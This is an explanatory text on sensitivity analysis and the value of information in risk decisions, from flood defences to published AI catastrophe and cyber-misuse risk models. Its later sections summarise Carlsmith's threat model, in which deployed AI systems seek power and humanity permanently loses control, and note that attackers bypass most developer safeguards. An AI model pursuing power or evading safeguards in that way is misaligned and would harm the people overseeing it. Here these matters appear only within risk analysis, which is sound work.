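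In their 2025 paper, Straub and colleagues extend the comparison to environmental decisions. One case is a basin for holding back floodwater on the Danube in Bavaria, which would cost €41.8 million and reduce flood damage by an expected €48.5 million:

| Input | First-order index | Information value |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect damage, as a share of direct damage | 0.34 | €215,000 |
| Error in the height of the dikes | 0.05 | €200 |
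| Rate of outflow through a broken dike | 0.01 | 0 |

The ranking is the same, but the euro values show that no study of indirect damage is worth more than €215,000 for this decision, and that the height of the dikes is hardly worth studying. With a discount rate of 1% instead of 2%, the basin's expected net benefit rises to €27.7 million and every information value falls to practically zero, while the first-order indices do not change. These results come from an intermediate version of the model with only 200 runs, so they are better evidence of how the measures behave than of what the basin is worth.

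In the choice between three Swiss sites for nuclear waste, the rate of rock uplift has a large variance index at every site, because faster uplift makes exposure by erosion more likely. Its information value is zero, because the same site is safest at every rate. All the other uncertain inputs in the model also had zero information value, so the analysts could conclude that more data on them would not change the ranking of the sites on erosion.

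In the example of three hypothetical protection systems, where the middle system is best, the most valuable input to know is the strength of the cheapest system. Knowing it is worth €459,000, because if that system proved stronger than expected, it would be good enough and would save €2 million. Learning the typical load is slightly more likely to change the decision (37% against 36%) but is worth only €336,000. Learning the damage per unit of excess load has only about a 1% chance of changing the decision and is worth €2,000.

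Variance-based ranking is often a fair substitute for EVPPI. In the same paper, the two measures ranked the inputs in the same order when the designer could choose any strength instead of one of three systems. They differ most for yes-or-no decisions that are far from their switching value. Anyone who has already simulated all the options can estimate EVPPI from the same runs, so there is little reason to stop at variance-based ranking.

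### Asteroids and nuclear war

A dollar value for information requires a dollar value for the losses, and for a global catastrophe there is no agreed figure. Published estimates of the value of preventing one run from $10 billion to infinity, according to Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). Barrett avoids the problem by assuming that the decision maker wants the largest reduction in the probability of catastrophe per dollar. The value of research is then the largest sum that the decision maker could add to the cost of the best option after the research without getting a worse ratio than before it:

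value = E[cost before × (risk reduction after / risk reduction before) − cost after]

"Before" and "after" refer to the options that look best without and with the research.

The illustration has two options. Tracking asteroids and pushing them off course costs $7.5 billion and removes between 10% and 90% of the risk from asteroids that astronomers can see in time. Storing a year of food for everyone costs $1.8 trillion, assuming 7 billion people can each live on 70 cents a day, and removes between 10% and 90% of the risk from all asteroids, comets and nuclear war. Barrett puts the yearly probability of a catastrophic nuclear war between zero and one in a thousand, most likely one in ten thousand.

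When the analysis includes nuclear war, food storage reduces about two and a half times as much risk per dollar as tracking on average, but there is a 20% chance that tracking reduces more. Perfect information is then worth $2 billion. Without nuclear war, there is a 99.9% chance that tracking is better, and perfect information is worth $400 million. Looking at several risks together therefore changes both the recommendation and the value of research.

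Barrett describes the model as notional, and the smaller figure needs particular caution because, if the value comes only from cases in which research would change the ranking, it comes from about ten of the 10,000 simulated cases. He also suggests that research can have a positive value under his formula even if the best option is expected to stay the same. That is right if the ranking might still change. If it could not, the research would not, on average, change that option's expected cost and risk reduction, and the two terms would cancel, as they do in the ordinary calculation. The rule of buying the best ratio also ignores budgets, a large omission when one option costs 240 times as much as the other.

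### Objections

The formula no longer applies when a board sets a limit on risk instead of minimising expected cost. Under the confidence rule in the worked example, the company has to buy the safeguard. If it knew that p was below about 0.035, it could satisfy the rule without the safeguard. There is an 86% chance that p is that low, so knowing p would cut spending on the safeguard by about $26 million a year on average, compared with a value of $1.82 million under the expected-cost rule. There is also a 5% chance that the company would find the safeguard was not enough to satisfy the rule.

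A limit can also make information unwelcome. If the board's limit were $220 million, the company would narrowly meet it without the safeguard. Learning p could then never save the company money, and there is a 13% chance that it would have to buy the safeguard or find a stronger one. In the 2021 paper, Straub and colleagues discuss the same effect for structures whose failure probability is slightly below the legal limit. To rank inputs, they suggest either ignoring the limit or choosing the costs so that the switching value coincides with it. This is a reasonable fix for ranking, but it doesn't help a regulator, who should expect a firm just inside the limit to be reluctant to do research.

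Risk aversion is easier to handle, because u can stand for utility instead of dollars. The price of information is then the most the company could pay for it without lowering its expected utility below that of deciding without it. The other losses, O, may matter again, since a company that is already likely to lose a lot may weigh a further loss more heavily.

A study has no value for an irreversible decision if it finishes after the decision is made, however large the EVPPI. If the company can still change course, the study has value only for the years that remain. A two-year study of something that will stay true for five years yields three years of benefit, so at $0.49 million a year it has to cost less than about $1.5 million. This correction is easy to make, but the EVPPI printed in a table doesn't include it.

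An input can have a low information value even when it is poorly known. Knowing O is worth nothing here, although its range in dollars is very wide. If the company later used the same model to set its cash reserves, O would probably be the most valuable input to know. Analysts should therefore state the decision next to every information value, and should not delete an input because its value was zero for one decision.

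Some inputs would be very valuable to know but can't be studied, and the most extreme examples are matters of chance. For the three protection systems, knowing the greatest future load in advance would be worth €1.88 million, more than knowing any other input, but the load is random. Straub and colleagues therefore calculate the value of a perfect *model*, in which the decision maker knows everything except the outcome of chance. That value is €0.92 million, compared with an EVPI of €2.3 million. The AI company's figures already leave out chance, because N, p and D describe long-run averages.

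Running real attacks to see how many succeed would be impractical and unethical, so for inputs like p researchers have to use a substitute, such as an experiment in which volunteers attempt a harmless version of the task. Suppose that the gap between the experiment and a real attack has a log-spread of 0.9, and that the experiment could measure everything else about p. Then even an experiment with unlimited volunteers would reduce the log-spread of p only to 0.9, and would be worth $0.49 million a year rather than $1.82 million. The EVPPI is still useful as an upper limit, but the company should base its budget on the EVSI of a feasible study.

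### Do firms measure the wrong things?

Douglas Hubbard, a management consultant who wrote *How to Measure Anything*, claims that organisations tend to spend the most effort measuring the inputs with the least information value and neglect the valuable ones. He calls this the measurement inversion. He bases the claim on decision models from his own consulting practice. His clients are not a random sample of firms, because they had sought help with a difficult decision.

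A plausible explanation for the inversion is that easily measured inputs tend to be the ones people already know fairly well. In the worked example, the company could research O from its own invoices and N from its own logs, and knowing both would be worth $40,000 a year. In Howard's bidding example, the company's own cost was easier to investigate, but knowing the rival's bid was worth 27 times as much. Both examples are invented, so they show only that the inversion could happen.

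Felli and Hazen's cancer analysis is a real case that partly fits the claim, since the analysts examined inputs with low information value and overlooked the one with the highest. But it is a single case, and it concerns which inputs analysts chose to vary on paper, not which ones anyone paid to measure.

The more serious problem is that measuring an input lowers its information value. A firm that spent its whole research budget on the most valuable input would afterwards have a narrow range for that input and wide ranges for the rest. A consultant who arrived at that point would find that most of the effort had gone into an input with a low information value, and might call this an inversion. The Swiss study could mislead in the same way. Every input in its model had an information value of zero, but that is no evidence that the geologists' extensive assessments beforehand were wasted, because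 those assessments may be why the ranking of the sites was so clear.

A fair test of Hubbard's claim would calculate the value of information for each input before the research began, then compare it with what the organisation spent on that input. Without that comparison, the claim is a reasonable warning to check for the problem, but not an established fact about how firms behave.

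## Testing whether the ranking itself rests on guesses

Knowing p is worth $1.82 million a year to the AI company only if the log-spread of p is 1.2, and nobody has checked that figure either. A critic can turn this into an objection to the whole method:

1. Nobody can check the value of p before the decision.
2. The range for p comes from the same experts and the same thin evidence, so nobody can check the range.
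3. Variance shares and information values depend on the range.
4. The ranking of the inputs is therefore one more guess.

The claims about p and its range are correct. The claim about the measures is also correct, except that it doesn't apply to switching values under the expected-cost rule, which use only the means. But it doesn't follow that the ranking is a mere guess. A ranking may be the same for every range that anyone would defend, in which case nobody needs to know which range is right.

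In the example, the EVPPI formula gives a higher value to an input with a larger log-spread, whatever the safeguard costs. As long as the inputs are lognormal and independent, the ranking therefore depends only on the order of their log-spreads. The company has to believe that it knows N better than D and D better than p, but it doesn't need the exact log-spreads, such as 1.2 for p.

### Rerunning the analysis

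To find out how much a ranking owes to its assumptions, the analyst changes them and looks again:

1. Make the spread of each input narrower and then wider, as far as some informed person would go.
2. Replace the distribution with one from another family that has the same 5th and 95th percentiles.
3. Let the inputs move together.
4. Each time, record the order of the inputs and the best option.

The table gives the value of knowing each input, in millions of dollars a year. The mean of p stays at 0.02 unless otherwise noted.

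| Assumption changed | p | D | N | Best option now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.82 | 0.51 | 0.04 | Do not install |
| Log-spread of p is 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.04 | Do not install |
| Log-spread of p is 1.6 | 3.39 | 0.51 | 0.04 | Do not install |
| Log-spread of p is 1.6, with its median fixed, not its mean | 8.0 | 2.6 | 0.8 | Do not install |
| p is log-uniform, with the same 5th and 95th percentiles | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.04 | Do not install |
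| Logs of p and D have a correlation of 0.5 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 0.6 | Do not install |
| Logs of all three have correlations of 0.6 | 20.0 | 18.7 | 17.7 | Install |

The value of knowing p varies almost sevenfold as its log-spread goes from 0.8 to 1.6, and at 0.8 p ties with D. The $1.82 million estimate is therefore sensitive to the assumed spread. An analyst who thought the three spreads equally likely could average the resulting values and report $1.91 million, but readers couldn't tell from that average how much the value varies.

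It also matters what the analyst holds fixed while widening the range. A wider lognormal with the same median has a higher mean. If an expert has supplied a median, as many do, a log-spread of 1.6 raises the mean of p to 0.035, and a log-spread of about 1.9 raises it to 0.06, where the decision flips. (Impossible values of p, above 1, account for about $0.2 million of the $3.39 million and $0.8 million of the $8.0 million.)

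The log-uniform distribution spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of p between 0.0011 and 0.087 and gives none outside that range. Its mean is 0.0196, almost the same as before, and an expert who had given only the 5th and 95th percentiles would have no grounds to reject it. Yet the value of knowing p falls by 70%, because most of that value came from the small chance that p is far above 0.07, a region the expert said nothing about.

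Correlation between the inputs has the largest effect. In the last row, each input keeps its own distribution, but the mean misuse loss rises to about $65 million because high values of N, p and D now tend to occur together. The decision flips at a correlation of about 0.56, which an analyst who tested only the ranges would have missed.

### Searching for the worst case

Trying a few alternatives by hand leaves open the possibility that some other distribution would have changed the order. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, automate the search for the total-effect index, and their method needs no further runs of the model. It starts from the runs that the analyst has already made:

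1. Divide the space of input values into boxes, each holding at least 50 runs. A regression tree, an algorithm that splits data wherever the output changes most, draws the boxes.
2. For each box, calculate whether making its values slightly more probable would raise or lower the index.
3. Raise the probability of every box that pushes the index one way and lower the probability of every box that pushes it the other way.
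4. Recalculate all the indices from the old runs, giving each run more or less weight according to its new probability.
5. Repeat with larger changes, and stop when the sampling error, relative to the index, is 1.5 times what it was.

Hart and Gremaud then examine two extreme results, the one with the largest total change in the indices and the one with the largest change in each input's share of their sum. If the indices change but the shares don't, the ranking holds and only the sizes of the indices are in doubt. If two inputs swap places, we can't claim to know which matters more. If an index starts near zero and grows, fixing that input to simplify the model may be unsafe.

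They try this on the weighted sum 1.5X₁ + 1.25X₂ + X₃, whose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. The indices are about 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. The largest change in size lowers all three without changing their relative importance. The largest change in shares lowers the index of X₁ and raises the other two.

The Lorenz system, a small model of air circulation, is a harder test. Three of its six uncertain inputs vary by only 3% either side of their central values, and the other three vary by 20%. With 10,000 samples, the two most influential inputs stay at the top, but their order is uncertain. One input's index stays small under every change, so a modeller could safely hold that input constant.

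Indices can also look robust because of how the method was set up. When Hart and Gremaud gave that same minor input a skewed distribution and reran the method, all the indices looked robust. The tree had never split on this input, so every box included a region where its probability was close to zero. Because probabilities cannot fall below zero, the method could make only tiny changes. When they redrew the boxes, the indices moved more.

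They say the method works best when the distribution is close to uniform, which the AI company's lognormals are not. It also cannot extend an input's range, because no old runs exist outside that range, so it cannot be used for cases like the seepage rate at Yucca Mountain. The method is therefore a good check on a distribution's shape within agreed limits, but the limits must be justified separately.

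### Heavy tails

Lognormal damage has a long upper tail, but its mean and variance are finite. Some kinds of loss may follow a power law instead, in which the chance of exceeding x is

P(D > x) = (x₀ / x)ᵃ

for any x above a minimum x₀. The tail exponent a controls how fast large losses become rare. When a is 1, a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare.

The mean of a positive quantity is the area under its curve of P(D > x). For a power law this area is finite only if a is greater than 1. The mean of D² is the area under 2x × P(D > x), which shrinks more slowly, and it is finite only if a is greater than 2. There are therefore three cases:

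- If a is above 2, the mean and the variance both exist, and the methods described so far all apply.
- If a is above 1 but no higher than 2, the mean exists and the variance is infinite. The variance-based indices are undefined, because their formula divides by the variance.
- If a is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite too, and the expected-cost rule favours any safeguard that removes a fixed share of the loss, at any price.

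All of this is hard to see in a simulation. Every sample is finite, so the computer returns an index, but that index jumps whenever a bigger sample includes a larger loss.

If D follows a power law with an exponent of 1.5 and the same mean of $50 million, x₀ is about $16.7 million. The chance that D exceeds its switching value of $150 million barely changes, from 3.8% under the lognormal to 3.7%. But the value of knowing D rises from $0.51 million to $2.22 million a year, which moves D above p in the ranking. Variance shares can't be computed for this power law because its variance is infinite, but EVPPI can because it needs only a finite mean.

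Capping the damage restores a finite variance, but the ranking then depends on the cap. With this power law, p has the larger first-order index if the cap is below about $1.3 billion, and D does if the cap is higher.

### Weitzman's argument and Nordhaus's reply

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argues that such tails are close to unavoidable when nobody knows how widely a quantity can vary. He supposes that the logarithm of future consumption (what people have to live on) after climate damage follows a bell curve whose spread must be estimated from a finite number of observations. Averaging over the spreads that remain possible turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost identical in the middle but has power-law tails. More observations make the tail thinner but never remove it,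 because nobody has observed the extreme events.

Weitzman then asks how much consumption people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. As disasters get worse, their probability falls as a power of their scale, while the value of an extra unit to the survivors rises exponentially. The value rises faster than the probability falls, so the amount is infinite.

Weitzman keeps the answer finite by putting a floor under consumption. He ties the floor to a figure for how much society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction, and shows that the answer grows without limit as that figure rises, a result he calls the dismal theorem. His illustration uses a risk aversion of 2 and values catastrophe at 1,000 times present consumption per person. The utility of consumption C is then 1,001 − 1/C, so present consumption of 1 is worth 1,000. A 0.5% chance of total loss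 reduces that to 995, which is also the utility of living on one-sixth of present consumption for certain. People would therefore give up 83% of consumption to remove the risk. If catastrophe counts for 100 times consumption, about the usual value of one statistical life, the same calculation gives 33%. He thinks nobody can estimate this multiple to better than a factor of ten.

This is the most damaging form of the critic's objection, and it also applies to the AI company. If the company estimated the log-spread of D in Weitzman's way, the logarithm of D would have a Student-t distribution and the mean damage would be infinite, however much data the company had. As Weitzman acknowledges, a prior belief that rules out very large spreads firmly enough makes the mean finite, but its value then depends on that belief.

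William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, first replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), where he accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem's conditions are limited. A later draft, Nordhaus (2010), *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, works this out. If the probability density of consumption c falls like cᵏ as c approaches zero, and risk aversion is r, then expected utility is finite whenever k + 2 − r is above zero. With k = 1.5 and r = 2.5 it is finite, and with k = 1 and r = 3.5 it is infinite. Fat tails alone are therefore not enough. (He says that expected *marginal* utility, the quantity in Weitzman's theorem, is also finite in the milder case. His own condition for it, k + 1 − r above zero, gives exactly zero there, so it is infinite.)

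Nordhaus also objects to the utility function because it implies that society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in 10²⁰, which is implausible. His strongest objection is that the theorem leaves out policy. If nothing can stop the very worst asteroids, they don't affect which defence to choose, however terrible they are. O doesn't affect the AI company's decision for the same reason.

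He also offers a practical test. A planner who ignores earthquakes rarer than one in 100 years might keep buildings 100 metres from a fault. The planner then repeats the analysis with cut-offs of one in 1,000 years, one in 10,000, and so on. If the distance levels off, the analysis works, although the tail may matter. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, there is no best policy.

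The AI company can run the same test on its cap. With a tail exponent of 1.5, the value of knowing D is $1.95 million a year if damage cannot exceed $10 billion, $2.14 million with a cap of $100 billion and $2.20 million with a cap of $1 trillion, so it settles. With an exponent of 1 and a minimum of $10 million it never does:

| Cap on damage | Mean damage | Net benefit of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
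| $1 billion | $56m | −$18.8m |
| $1 trillion | $125m | −$5.0m |
| $100 trillion | $171m | +$4.2m |

The decision about the safeguard changes at a loss cap of about $12 trillion. A company that counts only its own losses can defend a much lower cap, since it cannot lose more than it owns. If it also counts harm to everyone else, it has to argue over how many trillions the cap should be, and the decision depends on the outcome.

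Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a real case in which the tail completely dominates the result. That does not refute Weitzman's warning, because he had already said that a bound makes the result finite but still dependent on where the bound is set. Weitzman (2011) later described himself as far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particulars. The practice for a risk analyst is the same under both positions: state the bound and show how the result changes when it moves.

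A confidence rule needs neither a cap nor a mean, because the chance that a loss exceeds a stated limit always exists. Monte Carlo filtering and the delta index also work without them. All three still depend on the choice of tail. For example, the chance that D is above $1 billion is about 1 in 60,000 with the lognormal and about 1 in 500 with the power law whose exponent is 1.5.

### What the model leaves out

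All these tests change the distributions of inputs already in the model, and no index can rank an input that the model omits. Doubt about the form of the model, including what it leaves out, is called structural uncertainty, and it is hard to bound for advanced AI. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, point out that most fields of risk at least have a list of the things that can go wrong. For example, a new drug may damage the liver, and doctors know what liver damage looks like. They argue that nobody can complete such a list for the most advanced AI systems. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, similarly argues, from philosophy, that uncertainty about the options and the possible states of the world affects every estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

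A 2023 reworking of a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives some idea of how much structure can matter. Carlsmith's 2021 model multiplies the probabilities of six steps that lead to a catastrophe by 2070, but does not represent when events happen or in what order. A modeller with a background in health economics took probabilities and dates from a 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk. Their median date for a catastrophe was 2054 to 2057, and their median date for solving alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) was 2060. A model that used only these medians would always put the solution after the catastrophe, although about a fifth of respondents expected it to come first. The modeller therefore drew dates at random from the answers and counted whichever event happened earlier. The estimated chance of a catastrophe from an AI outside human control fell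 from 9.8% to 6.7%.

The revised figure is not reliable. The modeller admitted to flaws in the survey and treated alignment as a single event that removes the risk entirely, and part of the fall came from cases in which some other disaster struck first. Comparing the two versions is more informative than either number. The step probabilities were the same in both, so the whole difference came from the structure. A tornado diagram of the six steps would not have shown this difference, because it would have had no bar for the date of a solution. A fall of a third would matter to someone who would act at 8%, but not to someone who would act at 1%.

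One way to address omissions, proposed by Carpenter and colleagues, is for one team to write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and for insurance underwriters, working separately, to estimate their probabilities and costs. A model can then include events that nobody had imagined before. US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, the government described an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta, down to the wind direction and the amount of radioactive caesium, and asked insurers to estimate their losses. Carpenter and colleagues accept that this cannot remove the ambiguity. The method also relies on somebody thinking of the right story.

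The other way is to use a switching value to work out how large an omission would have to be to change the decision. The switching value of D is $100 million above its mean, so any consequence the AI company forgot, such as a regulator shutting down its product after an attack, would have to add an average of $100 million per successful attack. The board can discuss whether that is plausible without listing everything it might have forgotten. Other omissions would reduce the safeguard's value. If half the attackers it stopped moved to another company's model, and the company cared about the harm wherever it happened, the safeguard would save $5 million a year instead of $10 million.

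### Reporting the result

If the order of the inputs and the best option stay the same through all these changes, the analyst has answered the critic. Rough ranges are then good enough, and paying experts to refine them would be a waste. If a defensible change reverses the order or the decision, the reply fails, and the analyst should call the result unstable and name the assumption responsible.

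N comes last in every run, so the AI company doesn't need to worry about whether its range for N is right. A narrower range for p or a heavier tail for D is enough to change the order of p and D, so the company should not set its research budget as if p clearly ranked first. The decision not to install holds for every spread in the table but fails if errors in the three inputs are strongly correlated. The most useful question to ask the experts next, which the original ranking could not have prompted, is therefore whether the things that would make p higher than they think would also raise N and D.

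## What sensitivity results have shown in published AI risk models

Few risk models for advanced AI have been published with a sensitivity analysis. Most of those that have work by multiplying guessed inputs, as the AI company does with N, p and D, so their results show which problems from the worked example occur in practice. In several cases, the largest changes in the result came from choices that were not on the modeller's list of inputs, such as who supplied the estimates or which kind of average was used for the headline figure.

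### Nine models of cyber misuse

The most detailed set of models comes from SaferAI, a research organisation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates the expected loss in dollars per year by multiplying four inputs: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

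The team estimated the inputs for three levels of AI. At the baseline, attackers have no useful AI. At the middle level they have the best systems of October 2025, and at the top level they have a system that can do every task on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 exercises in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them.

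No data connect benchmark scores to the success of real attacks, so the team relied on judgement. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists it approached agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss them as a group and then estimate again. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. The team split the probability of success into steps, which gave ten inputs, and planned to collect estimates at five levels of difficulty, each with a range and reasons. Repeating this for the other eight scenarios was impractical, so a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, generated answers in the roles of five invented experts, and one human specialist checked for implausible values.

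For each of the four inputs, Murray and colleagues then calculated a delta index, which measures how far learning that input would shift the distribution of the loss. They conclude that all four contribute similarly to the uncertainty, and that knowing any one of them would not explain the total.

This doesn't show what to study first, because delta doesn't take decisions into account. The indices also depend on the experts' ranges, and the Delphi study gives some reason to doubt those. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation between each expert's distance from the group's mean and the width of that expert's range. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8, averaging 0.38, so at least one expert's ranges hardly widened as their guesses got further from the mean. The team also points out that the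 whole group could still be wrong.

The middle level is already out of date. In October 2025 the best results the team used were 55% of tasks on Cybench, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.5% on BountyBench. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the Cybench tasks it attempted. Developers publish BountyBench scores much less often, so progress on it is harder to judge. Inputs the team linked to Cybench are now close to the top level, which was hypothetical when the experts considered it.

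### What the Shapley shares divide

The same paper contains Shapley values, which earlier served to divide up the variance of an output. Here they divide something else, the *change* in mean risk between the baseline and a given level of AI. The calculation is short:

1. For each input, divide its mean with AI by its mean without AI.
2. Take the logarithm of each ratio. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so an input adds the same amount whatever order the inputs change in, and its Shapley value is simply this logarithm.
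3. Divide each logarithm by the sum of their absolute values, to get percentages.

If AI doubles the number of attackers, has no effect on attempts, raises the probability of success by half and reduces the damage by a fifth, risk rises by a factor of 2.4. The shares are 52% for attackers, 0% for attempts, 31% for success and −17% for damage.

An input gets a share of zero if AI doesn't affect it, even if nobody knows its value to within a factor of a hundred, while an input that everyone is sure will double gets a large share. The shares therefore help someone decide which effect of AI to defend against, but not which input to research.

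No single input was the main driver in all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the main driver in any of them. The simulated experts' reasons included the risk of attracting police attention and a shortage of infrastructure.

AI at the October 2025 level raised the estimated risk in seven scenarios and lowered it in two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues give two explanations for the decreases. The simulated experts often argued that existing AI tools would hinder attackers. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline's, which removed part of the upper tail and so lowered the mean. For example, if the log-spread of a lognormal input shrinks from 1.2 to 0.8 and its median stays the same, its mean falls by a third. The estimated risk can therefore fall even when no expert's best guess has gone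 down.

### Human and simulated experts

The ransomware scenario for small firms has both human and simulated estimates, so it is the only direct test of the method used for the other eight scenarios. The human and simulated probabilities differed by 6% on average and by at most 15%. Simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower than the human ones.

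Errors of that size compound, so if two inputs are each 70% lower, their product is 11 times lower. In the full model, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The human estimates also had a much heavier upper tail, which put the mean above the 75th percentile.

Neither group's estimates can be checked against a true value. Choosing one group over the other changed the result by a factor of ten, but this choice has no delta index because it is not one of the four inputs. Murray and colleagues accept that the simulated estimates may be systematically too low. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can still help with relative questions such as which risks to prioritise.

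Even the relative results may be biased. If the simulated experts underestimate the growth of quantities but not of probabilities, the Shapley shares overstate the contribution of the probability of success. Comparisons between scenarios are safer only if the bias is about the same in each, which nobody can check with only one human study.

### Independence and omissions

Each pass of the simulation uses one expert's estimates but draws the inputs independently of one another. Critics object that real attackers and defenders respond to each other. If a type of attack becomes very profitable, more people will attempt it, and if companies lose enough money, they will improve their defences. Multiplying four separate inputs leaves out both responses.

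Some critics would rather ask experts to estimate the total damage directly, so that the experts can take such responses into account. These critics add that easy agreement on narrow questions may be misleading. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, which the modellers have already decided for them.

The SaferAI team accepts that treating the inputs as independent is a limitation. It could link them with copulas, functions that combine separate distributions into one correlated distribution, but the strength of each link would be another guess. The team defends narrow questions because experts find them easier to reason about. Experts who disagree on a broad question may just be picturing different attacks. A direct estimate of total risk also can't show which input a mitigation should target.

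Both sides have a point, and asking for both kinds of estimate would help settle the disagreement. The gap between the directly estimated total and the product would roughly measure what the model's structure leaves out. The team says it would like to do this but has lacked the money and the experts' time.

None of the nine models is tied to a decision, although Murray and colleagues say in their methodology paper that risk models should help people make go/no-go decisions about developing and deploying AI. The cyber models assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities. The team considered adding an input for the probability that attackers get past the developer's safeguards, but left it out because attackers can still bypass most safeguards. Developers have more control over that input than any other, so anyone using the models to choose a safeguard would have to add it.

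### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith's six-step model of AI catastrophe, introduced earlier, has the same multiplicative form but no money in it. It covers catastrophes caused by AI systems that seek power against human wishes, and each probability is conditional on the steps before it:

| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Total if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Building advanced AI that can plan and understand its situation becomes feasible | 65% | 7.9% |
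| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 6.4% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% | 7.9% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 12.8% |
| The outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The step probabilities multiply to about 5%. The last column is a simple one-way analysis that divides this total by each step's probability, which gives the total if that step were certain. Making any single step certain would raise the total to at most 13%, and making both of the 40% steps certain would raise it to 32%. Lowering any one step far enough could reduce the total to almost nothing.

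Carlsmith later revised his estimate to about 10% without publishing new values for the six steps, so readers can't tell which inputs changed. Raising either of the 40% steps to 78% would produce that figure, as would smaller increases in several steps.

### From 18.7% to 1.6%

In 2022 the philanthropic Future Fund ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI. Its central estimate of the probability of catastrophe given human-level AI was 15%. It would have considered a shift to below 7% or above 35% a major update, and a risk as low as 3% a reason to change direction.

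One entry was *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by the health economist Bates (also posted under the name Froolow). He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps, with some changes to fit the contest. Multiplying the average answers gave an overall risk of 18.7%, while the average answer when he asked for the overall risk directly was 23.2%. Among the self-described experts, the product was 29.6% and the direct estimate was 39.1%. The direct estimates may be higher because the steps leave something out, or because people are poor at multiplying six probabilities in their heads.

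Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used on the question of why astronomers have found no alien civilisations:

1. For each step, pick one respondent's answer at random.
2. Multiply the six answers to get one synthetic forecast.
3. Repeat 5,000 times.

About half of the synthetic forecasts were below 3%, and around 5% were above 50%. The geometric mean, taken over odds (the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen), was 1.6%. Low answers have more influence than high ones when probabilities are multiplied. A single answer of 10% cuts the product by a factor of ten, while an answer of 100% leaves it unchanged.

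He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. As a check, he ran the method on Carlsmith's own figures with tiny random variations, and the result stayed close to the original estimate. This supports his claim that the spread of opinion causes the drop, but it doesn't show that the geometric mean is the right summary.

The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% has two parts. Bates had also averaged the survey answers as odds, which gives confident answers more weight. If two people say 10% and 99%, the ordinary mean is 54.5%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 77%. The simulation drew from the raw answers instead, which removed this averaging, and the mean of the same 5,000 forecasts was about 9.6%. Using the geometric mean of the forecasts lowered the result from 9.6% to 1.6%.

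By the contest's standards, an estimate of 1.6% was a reason for the fund to change direction, while 9.6% was within the range it already considered normal. The choice of average, which was not one of the six inputs, therefore determined whether the result called for a change.

### Why decisions about expected loss follow the mean

The MTAIR project, which models the risks of transformative AI, rebuilt Carlsmith's model in the modeling software Analytica. Its paper *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* starts from Carlsmith's 5% estimate and gradually widens the distribution around each of the six inputs. The median falls to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes. With enough uncertainty, even the 75th percentile falls.

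The reason is a standard identity for two uncertain quantities x and y, where E is the mean and cov the covariance:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

If the inputs are independent, the covariance is zero and, as with N, p and D, the output's mean depends only on the inputs' means, however wide the distributions are. (The mean in the Analytica model does fall very slightly, because the project held each input's median fixed instead of its mean.) The output's median can still change with the width of the distributions, because it doesn't depend on how high the few highest values are.

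Expected loss depends on the mean risk. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true risk of a catastrophe is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is 50%. The overall chance of a catastrophe is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.1%, although the median risk is 0.1%. A safeguard that removed the risk and cost 3% of the potential loss would be worth buying, but someone who used the median would turn it down.

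The astronomers instead want to know how likely it is that the number of other civilisations is below one. That probability depends on the lower part of the distribution, and wider uncertainty raises it. A board with a confidence rule also needs to know about one part of a distribution rather than its mean.

Bates's main practical advice, to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, also holds despite the objection. In the invented example, a company that could learn the true risk before buying the safeguard would buy it only one time in ten. In the other nine cases, it would save the safeguard's cost, 3% of the potential loss, and accept a 0.1% risk of that loss instead. The information is therefore worth 0.9 × 2.9%, or about 2.6% of the potential loss. If the risk were known to be exactly 5.1%, the same research would be worth nothing.

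### Which step is most worth learning

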